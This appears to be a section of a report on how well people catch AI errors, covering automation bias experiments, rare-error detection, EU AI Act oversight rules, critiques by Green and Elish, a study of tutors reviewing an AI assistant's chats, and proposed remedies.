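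*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports the same difference between junior and senior staff. It also cites a simulation in which wrong advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were with no advice. Explanations from the AI did not reliably help and sometimes made people trust its mistakes more, so explanations alone may not be enough to make users good checkers.

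Some of the evidence for automation bias exaggerates it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people earn money by finishing small tasks quickly, and asked them questions they had no stake in. Studies of experts doing a task from their own job found much weaker bias or none. This general pattern may well be right, but Biro's doctors were experts too, and answering patients is part of their job, though it is also the sort of chore that people want to get through.

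Bainbridge's advice that operators keep doing the work by hand suggests another remedy, having people make up their own minds before they see the machine's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 per cent), the AI's wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgment about whether the share was above 25 per cent.

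The 7 per cent rate isn't comparable with Biro's result, though it looks far better. The 560 cases include those in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, where nobody could abandon a correct judgment for a wrong one. Among the cases where experts could make that mistake, the rate must have been higher. Correct advice led experts to correct only 29 wrong judgments, so on this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure did not make experts follow wrong advice more often, but when they did follow it under pressure, their estimates were further out.

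*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at West Point, the American military academy, with the general public on an identification task. Both groups answered before seeing the AI's answer. One group switched to a wrong answer 9 per cent of the time, and the other less than half as often. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they switched to a wrong answer. Similarly, the experts in the *EduPanel* test rarely changed their own ratings, whether or not the AI was right.

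So judging first seems to protect a person's own answer but make her less willing to learn from a better one. It also uses up nearly all the time the AI was supposed to save. A quicker version is to decide in advance only what the answer has to contain, as the curators in Karnataka did when they settled the learning objectives before the AI wrote the lesson.

### Why rare errors get through

AI systems make fewer mistakes than they used to, which makes the remaining ones harder to catch. In experiments on tasks like looking for weapons in X-rayed luggage, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Boredom is part of the reason, as it was for Bainbridge's operators. But a careful reviewer who never got bored would also miss more, because it makes sense to object less often when mistakes are rare.

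The *EduPanel* figures show why. If 200 of 1,000 items are wrong, a reviewer like those experts would object to 88 of them and to 80 of the 800 correct items, so slightly more than half of her objections would be justified. If the AI improves until only 10 of 1,000 items are wrong, and she objects as readily as before, she will catch four or five of the errors and object to 99 correct items. More than 95 per cent of her objections will then be unjustified. She will learn to object only when she is surer, and so will let through errors that look less suspicious.

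Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for this kind of judgment, can estimate roughly how far she should go. In this model, each item strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious, and she objects when her suspicion passes a threshold. The levels of suspicion for correct items form a bell curve, and those for wrong items form a second bell curve of the same width, centred a little higher. If she objects to 44 per cent of the errors and 10 per cent of the correct items, the centres of the two curves are about 1.13 standard deviations apart. The model also assumes that her threshold is the best one when a fifth of the items are wrong, and that the harm from each missed error and each false alarm stays the same when that share changes. The best threshold then rises as errors become rarer.

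| Share of items that are wrong | Errors in 1,000 items | Share of errors she should catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 200 | 44% | 112 |
| 1 in 20 | 50 | 6% | 47 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.1% | 10 |

Real reviewers won't adjust this much, and some errors are so obvious that anyone would catch them, but the direction is clear. As the AI improves, fewer errors get through, which benefits everyone, while the reviewer's own contribution shrinks to almost nothing. An organisation that counts her as a second safeguard then has only one. The threshold also depends on the consequences of a false alarm, so an employer who wants staff to catch rare errors should make it easy and safe to raise a doubt that turns out to be wrong. The Houston teachers who feared for their jobs were in the opposite position.

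Experiments with planted errors probably overstate how well people catch errors. More than a fifth of the replies that Biro's doctors read were faulty, so the doctors could easily have become suspicious. At an error rate of 1 per cent, each doctor would have to read about 400 replies to encounter four errors, and few doctors would volunteer for that.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes the nearest thing to a natural example, a small audit of 50 notes that an AI had drafted for patients leaving hospital. One note recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked on the drafts removed the false entry, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. This catch rate is far higher than one would expect from the table, perhaps because an invented treatment is easy to check against the patient's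 record. The audit also found six drafts that left something out. However, 21 of the 36 notes that the doctors had written by hand for the same patients left out the same item, so not everything an AI omits is an error.

Employers could make errors less rare by mixing a few known ones into ordinary work. Reviewers would have a reason to stay alert, and employers would learn what share of the planted errors they catch. This would be difficult with printed lessons, since a planted error could reach a class, but it is simple with AI drafts if the software removes the error before anyone sends the draft.

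### When people with AI do better

Checking does work well where the checker knows independently what the answer should be. *For the record* reports that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Most such errors are wrong words, which a reader who knows the case can often spot, as the Kannada curators did.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which general cardiologists assessed patients with help from AMIE, a medical AI system. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5 per cent of AMIE's responses, but they identified most of them, and assessments made with AMIE's help contained fewer errors overall. AMIE corrected itself when a cardiologist questioned a hallucination, but this helps only if the cardiologist already suspects an error.

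The trial did not test AMIE working alone, and people don't always add to what a good system can do by itself. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a randomised trial of doctors who diagnosed written cases with or without an AI model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the doctors' reasoning, although the model did well on its own. A later trial found a modest improvement, and other work suggests that training in how to use AI may increase the benefit.

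Presumably some of the doctors rejected good advice, as both groups in the West Point study did. In the error model, these are the mistakes that a free teacher adds. Experiments that test reviewers only on planted errors can't measure these mistakes, because a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

Where AI does help, it usually helps the less skilled most. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a list of possible diagnoses from an AI improved the accuracy of less experienced doctors but not of specialists. The supplied lessons in Virginia also helped less skilled teachers most. But Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that in more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the American veterans' health system, an AI detector raised detection rates for doctors at every skill level.

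The blood disorder study also found that most of the beginners' improvement disappeared when the AI's output was biased, and that having the model reason for longer did not restore it. Unlike the Virginia teachers, a junior doctor who reads a new AI answer has no editor to check it first, and the specialists who could spot the error don't need the AI's help.

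## Laws and workplace studies on whether oversight is meaningful

The doctors and volunteers in these experiments could overrule the AI whenever they wanted. At work, a person who spots an error may lack the authority or time to stop it. The European Union has tried to guarantee overseers the power to overrule AI in Article 14 of its 2024 AI Act.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only "high-risk" AI systems, those whose uses could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It currently requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use (European Commission, *Article 14*). Suppliers can build safeguards into the system, tell customers which ones to put in place, or do both.

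The supplier must also enable the overseer to do five things. She must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, well enough to notice when it behaves strangely. She must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name, and interpret the output correctly. She must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case, and stop the whole system safely.

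An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but can't test so directly whether an overseer stays aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much anyway, since the doctors in Biro's study presumably knew that AI drafts can be wrong. The article doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer has to catch or how much time she should have for each case. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The law therefore covers two parts of meaningful oversight, knowledge and authority, but whether it covers time depends on how "support" is interpreted.

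The strictest rule applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, though police and border authorities can be exempt. If each checker has a 40 per cent chance of noticing a false match and they judge independently, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them will notice it. The gain shrinks if the second checker can see that the first has approved the match.

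### Which school uses count as high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe four high-risk uses of AI in education: deciding who gets into a school or course, evaluating what pupils have learned, judging which level of education suits someone, and watching for cheating in tests.

The European Commission interprets the second of these uses narrowly. An AI system that marks work is high-risk if the marks count towards a final grade, but not if it only gives feedback while the pupil is still learning. In the Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a tool that corrects pronunciation is not high-risk, but a learning assistant that writes a report after each unit is, because teachers use the reports when deciding grades.

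A lesson planner does none of the four things. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data in teaching* (2026) list lesson planning among the ordinary ways teachers use AI. Article 14 would therefore probably not cover the Turkish assistant or the Karnataka lesson planner if a European school adopted them.

The Commission's non-binding document lists questions for teachers and schools to ask themselves about such tools. Teachers can easily find out whether they are allowed to override the AI, or whether the school has a procedure for reporting faults. "Can I detect if the AI has made a mistake?" is much harder to answer, because teachers don't know about the mistakes they missed. The Commission also acknowledges that, as schools turn to general-purpose AI, the task of judging whether a tool suits teaching is moving from developers to teachers.

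The educators' guidelines of March 2026 classify software that tracks pupils' progress as high-risk, but under the draft of May 2026, platforms that track progress and pass insights to teachers should generally not count as high-risk. The draft is the better guide because the Commission wrote it to explain the categories. A head teacher who had read only the March guidelines would misclassify these platforms.

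The high-risk duties do not apply to schools yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as grading and admissions, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note on the amending law by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The educators' guidelines still give the old date.

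### Green, Elish and the replies

Ben Green of the University of Michigan's Ford School thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, so the policies make faulty or controversial systems look acceptable by promising a check that doesn't work. Agencies and suppliers can then avoid responsibility for the harm these systems cause, because a person was supposed to be watching.

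Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all before adopting one, and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. U.S. policymakers are moving in the direction he warned about. Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that a human reviewer is becoming their default safeguard for AI in government.

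Responsibility can also fall on the overseer. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. She coined the term for cases where people blame someone who had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC's event page, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. Elish's cases show that this happens, but a handful of famous accidents can't show how often.

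There are good replies to Green, at least where Article 14 applies. Oversight is only one duty alongside risk assessment, good data, activity logs and accuracy, and it is meant particularly for risks that remain after the other measures. Suppliers also can't escape these duties by adding a reviewer, because human involvement doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk under the draft guidelines, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. Green's claim about ability is also too strong for some kinds of work, since human review removed most serious errors from speech-recognition notes.

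His objection is much stronger for systems outside the high-risk category. When a school tells parents that a teacher checks every AI-generated worksheet, that check may be the only safeguard, and no law requires anyone to find out whether it works.

Elish objects to holding operators responsible for what they can't control. An employer can meet that objection and still hold someone responsible, either by giving the operator more control or by moving the blame. Texas moved some of the blame when its agency fired the vendor responsible for Bluebonnet's errors. This was possible partly because the errors were in every copy. A teacher who hands out a faulty AI worksheet may have the only copy, so her employer will find it easier to blame her than the supplier.

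### Four conditions for control

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues set out four conditions for meaningful human control of an AI system. The system must have clear limits on where it may operate, especially in morally sensitive matters. People and the system must represent the task in compatible ways. People's responsibilities must match their real capacity for control, and the system's actions must be clearly linked to people's decisions. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) applies these conditions to schools. The table covers a teacher whose school enforces a script and an office worker who must approve a fixed number of AI drafts a day.

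| Condition | Teacher under a fidelity rule | Reviewer with a quota |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on where the system operates | Mostly met, since the script covers a fixed part of the day | Met only if the employer keeps some cases away from the AI |
| Compatible pictures of the task | Partly met, since she knows the steps but often not the reasons for them | Doubtful, since she sees the answer but often not what it rests on |
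| Responsibility matches control | Not met, since she answers for lessons she may not change | Not met, since she may change anything but lacks the time |
| Clear links to human decisions | Met for the publisher's choices, though she may have no way to reach the publisher | Met on paper, since the log records her approval of every draft |

The fourth condition can work against the reviewer. A log showing that she approved every draft makes her look responsible for decisions she barely made, which creates a moral crumple zone.

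The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green on overseers with tight schedules and many cases to review. An example with invented numbers shows how a quota affects the share of errors caught. Suppose a reviewer has 360 minutes for 120 drafts. A thorough check takes nine minutes and catches 60 per cent of errors, while a glance takes one minute and catches 10 per cent. She has time for 30 thorough checks and 90 glances, which would catch about 22 per cent of the errors. If the quota fell to 60 drafts, she could check 37 thoroughly, glance at the rest, and catch about 41 per cent.

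Letting her choose what to check also helps. If she kept the quota of 120 but could pick out 30 drafts containing half the errors, she would catch 35 per cent of all errors. That is about two-thirds of the benefit of halving the quota, at no cost to the employer. It depends on her having some idea where the errors are.

### Eight tutors over three months

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) studied eight overseers who had an easy quota and plenty of freedom but could change almost nothing. They were student tutors on a university statistics course in which 159 students used an AI assistant to work through exercises. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised chats a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

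The study was action research, in which researchers try to improve a situation while they study it. One researcher sat in on the weekly staff meetings. The team also held workshops after six and twelve weeks and gave the tutors four questionnaires. The team changed the software in week nine, and the tutors used the new version for about three weeks.

Students saw the assistant's answers before a tutor read the chat, so the tutor could no longer override them. The lecturer also wanted to check how good the tutors' feedback was before letting it affect the assistant, and the team used that feedback only once, in week nine.

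The tutors found the work tolerable. The load was manageable, and they could choose their own methods and, from what they mentioned, their own hours. There were 2,493 interactions over the term. If each was a separate chat, eight tutors each reading five a week for twelve weeks would cover 480, about a fifth. Faas and colleagues point out that nobody could have followed all the interactions in real time.

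Holding the tutors' interest was harder. They called the work "boring", "tedious" and "like a chore", and brought it up less and less in the weekly meetings. They found it interesting when they expected their feedback to improve the assistant or when they learned something for their own teaching. One tutor called correcting the assistant's misbehaviour "a dopamine hit". Another said the problem was that the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", not the time it took, so a smaller quota would probably not have helped that tutor much.

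| Change to the software | How the tutors responded |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing chats, for example by length | Liked it, because they could pick more interesting chats, but still found the work repetitive |
| A page for sharing chats with the other tutors | Liked the sense of community |
| Comments on the feedback they had written | Found them useful but wanted them more often |
| New instructions for the assistant, based on the tutors' feedback | Felt the work had more point, but wanted continuous changes |
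| Messages to individual students | Had mixed uses for it, and one tutor used it to criticise the AI |
| A list of chats saved for later | Said little about it, though one used it to discuss cases with colleagues |

After the changes, seven of the eight tutors rated their mastery of the task higher, and the eighth gave the same rating as before. Earlier in the term, only one tutor's answers had shown the growth in mastery that usually comes with practice. However, seven tutors rated the task the same or worse for connecting them with other people, although they had praised the sharing page. The questionnaires can't show which change had which effect, because there were only eight tutors, six changes were made at once and exams were approaching.

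The tutors remained unsure whether their feedback mattered, and Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can solve this if the feedback doesn't reach the system. The tutors had discretion over how they did the job but almost no influence on the outcome. A teacher who quietly rewrites a script has more influence over what her pupils learn.

The tutors also disagreed about what counted as an error. One realised that a behaviour had seemed like a problem in one chat and its opposite had seemed like a problem in another. Until the people who run the course decide what the assistant should do, nobody can say what share of its errors the tutors caught. Reading Mastery teachers have an advantage because their script specifies which of the children's answers are correct.

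This is useful evidence about how oversight feels, but the researchers didn't count how many errors the tutors noticed. A filter that leads tutors to the most interesting chats may lead them away from dull ones with serious mistakes, so they could enjoy the work more while catching a smaller share of errors. Faas and colleagues also worry about tutors who valued the job because they learned from the assistant. A tutor who gets her ideas from the system becomes less able to judge it independently.

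### How often people override AI at work

Researchers have rarely spent months studying overseers in real jobs. The two exceptions Faas and colleagues name are a year-long study of AI in radiation oncology and interviews with developers who supervise software agents. Both focused on the loss of mastery and autonomy.

Most of the field evidence on overrides comes from government, and Green collects much of it. American judges often set aside the recommendations of software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. They clearly have the authority to do so, but their changes weren't necessarily improvements. In London, police officers who checked matches from live facial recognition accepted many that turned out to be wrong.

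The most encouraging case is the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software gives staff a risk score for each family reported. For a time, a fault made some scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation in those cases, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family and could form their own view, like the doctors who removed an invented splint from a discharge note.

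An employer can learn very little about the quality of checking from the override rate alone. Suppose that 10 of 100 AI recommendations are wrong and two reviewers each reject nine. One rejects nine of the wrong ones, while the other rejects nine at random and on average catches fewer than one error. Both have an override rate of 9%. The edit rates for teachers who used AI are equally ambiguous. To learn which rejected items were wrong, an employer needs someone to independently check a sample of both rejected and accepted items.

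### Remedies and the evidence for them

Researchers have tested some of the proposed remedies, though seldom on the question of whether overseers at work catch more errors.

| Remedy | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Practice without the tool | Indirect support from school mathematics, but no direct test on error-catching |
| Planted errors | Experimenters use them to measure error-catching, while their use as training rests on teachers' experience |
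| Drafting or judging first | Experiments, with mixed results |
| Written reasons for changes | Proposed |
| Fast channels for correction | The opinions of eight tutors |
| A share in design | A few examples, without comparison groups |

In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods*, Engelhardt (2026) describes how he combines the first two in his physics courses. His students write a short simulation themselves, watch it fail when they choose bad settings, and reproduce it in a quiz without AI. They let software do the work only after that. He also hands out simulations with a subtle fault, such as a force with the wrong sign, and grades students on finding it. His classes are small, and he has no controlled data on whether these methods work.

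Engelhardt cites three decades of research on calculators as support. Calculators did no harm, and often helped, where teachers deliberately kept up pupils' understanding of numbers. This is good evidence that people can keep a skill while a machine does the routine part. But calculators rarely make mistakes, so the research provides little evidence about whether practice helps people catch a machine's errors.

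Planted errors are only useful where people agree on what counts as an error. Everyone would agree that a force with the wrong sign is wrong, but the statistics tutors could not agree on how much help the assistant should give. An employer who planted "errors" on a question like that would be testing whether reviewers share the manager's preferences.

The medical and West Point experiments suggested that drafting an answer before seeing advice helps people keep their own correct answers, but it also leads them to reject good advice. Engelhardt requires a step that takes less work, predicting the sign, units and rough size of a result before running the simulation. A teacher could do the same by working out two or three answers before she opens an AI-written answer key. He also warns against relying on a second run of the same AI, because both runs share the same blind spots. Their agreement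 is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right, although a disagreement still shows where to look.

Requiring staff to give written reasons would leave a record that an employer could learn from. But if they must give reasons only for changes, accepting the AI's answer becomes easier than correcting it, and the labelling experiment suggests that this could well increase automation bias. Also asking for reasons on a random sample of accepted drafts would reduce this difference, though staff could still write "looks fine" without reading anything.

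When correction is fast, the main question is how many people each correction reaches. In Texas, a reported error stayed in the official text until the board voted. A statistics tutor's message corrected one student's misunderstanding, while new instructions for the assistant changed its answers for everyone. AI suppliers can make such changes in hours, without reprinting anything, but a bad correction would spread just as fast. Someone has to check the corrections too, so the lecturer's caution about using the tutors' feedback was reasonable for a first term. The tutors' experience suggests that people will lose interest in reporting faults if this check takes months.

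When overseers help with design, their work comes before the AI writes anything. The Karnataka curators did this by correcting the learning objectives, and the English plans that followed needed few changes. But nobody compared those plans with ones written from uncorrected objectives. Faas and colleagues call such work anticipatory oversight and expect it to be more varied than reading logs, though they say that nobody has yet studied it empirically. Viberg and colleagues describe PromptHive, a tool that involves teachers in writing AI-generated feedback. They also cite research in which giving teachers more say in AI-based training helped most those who already wanted to improve. So inviting people to help design a system may mainly attract those who were already checking it carefully.
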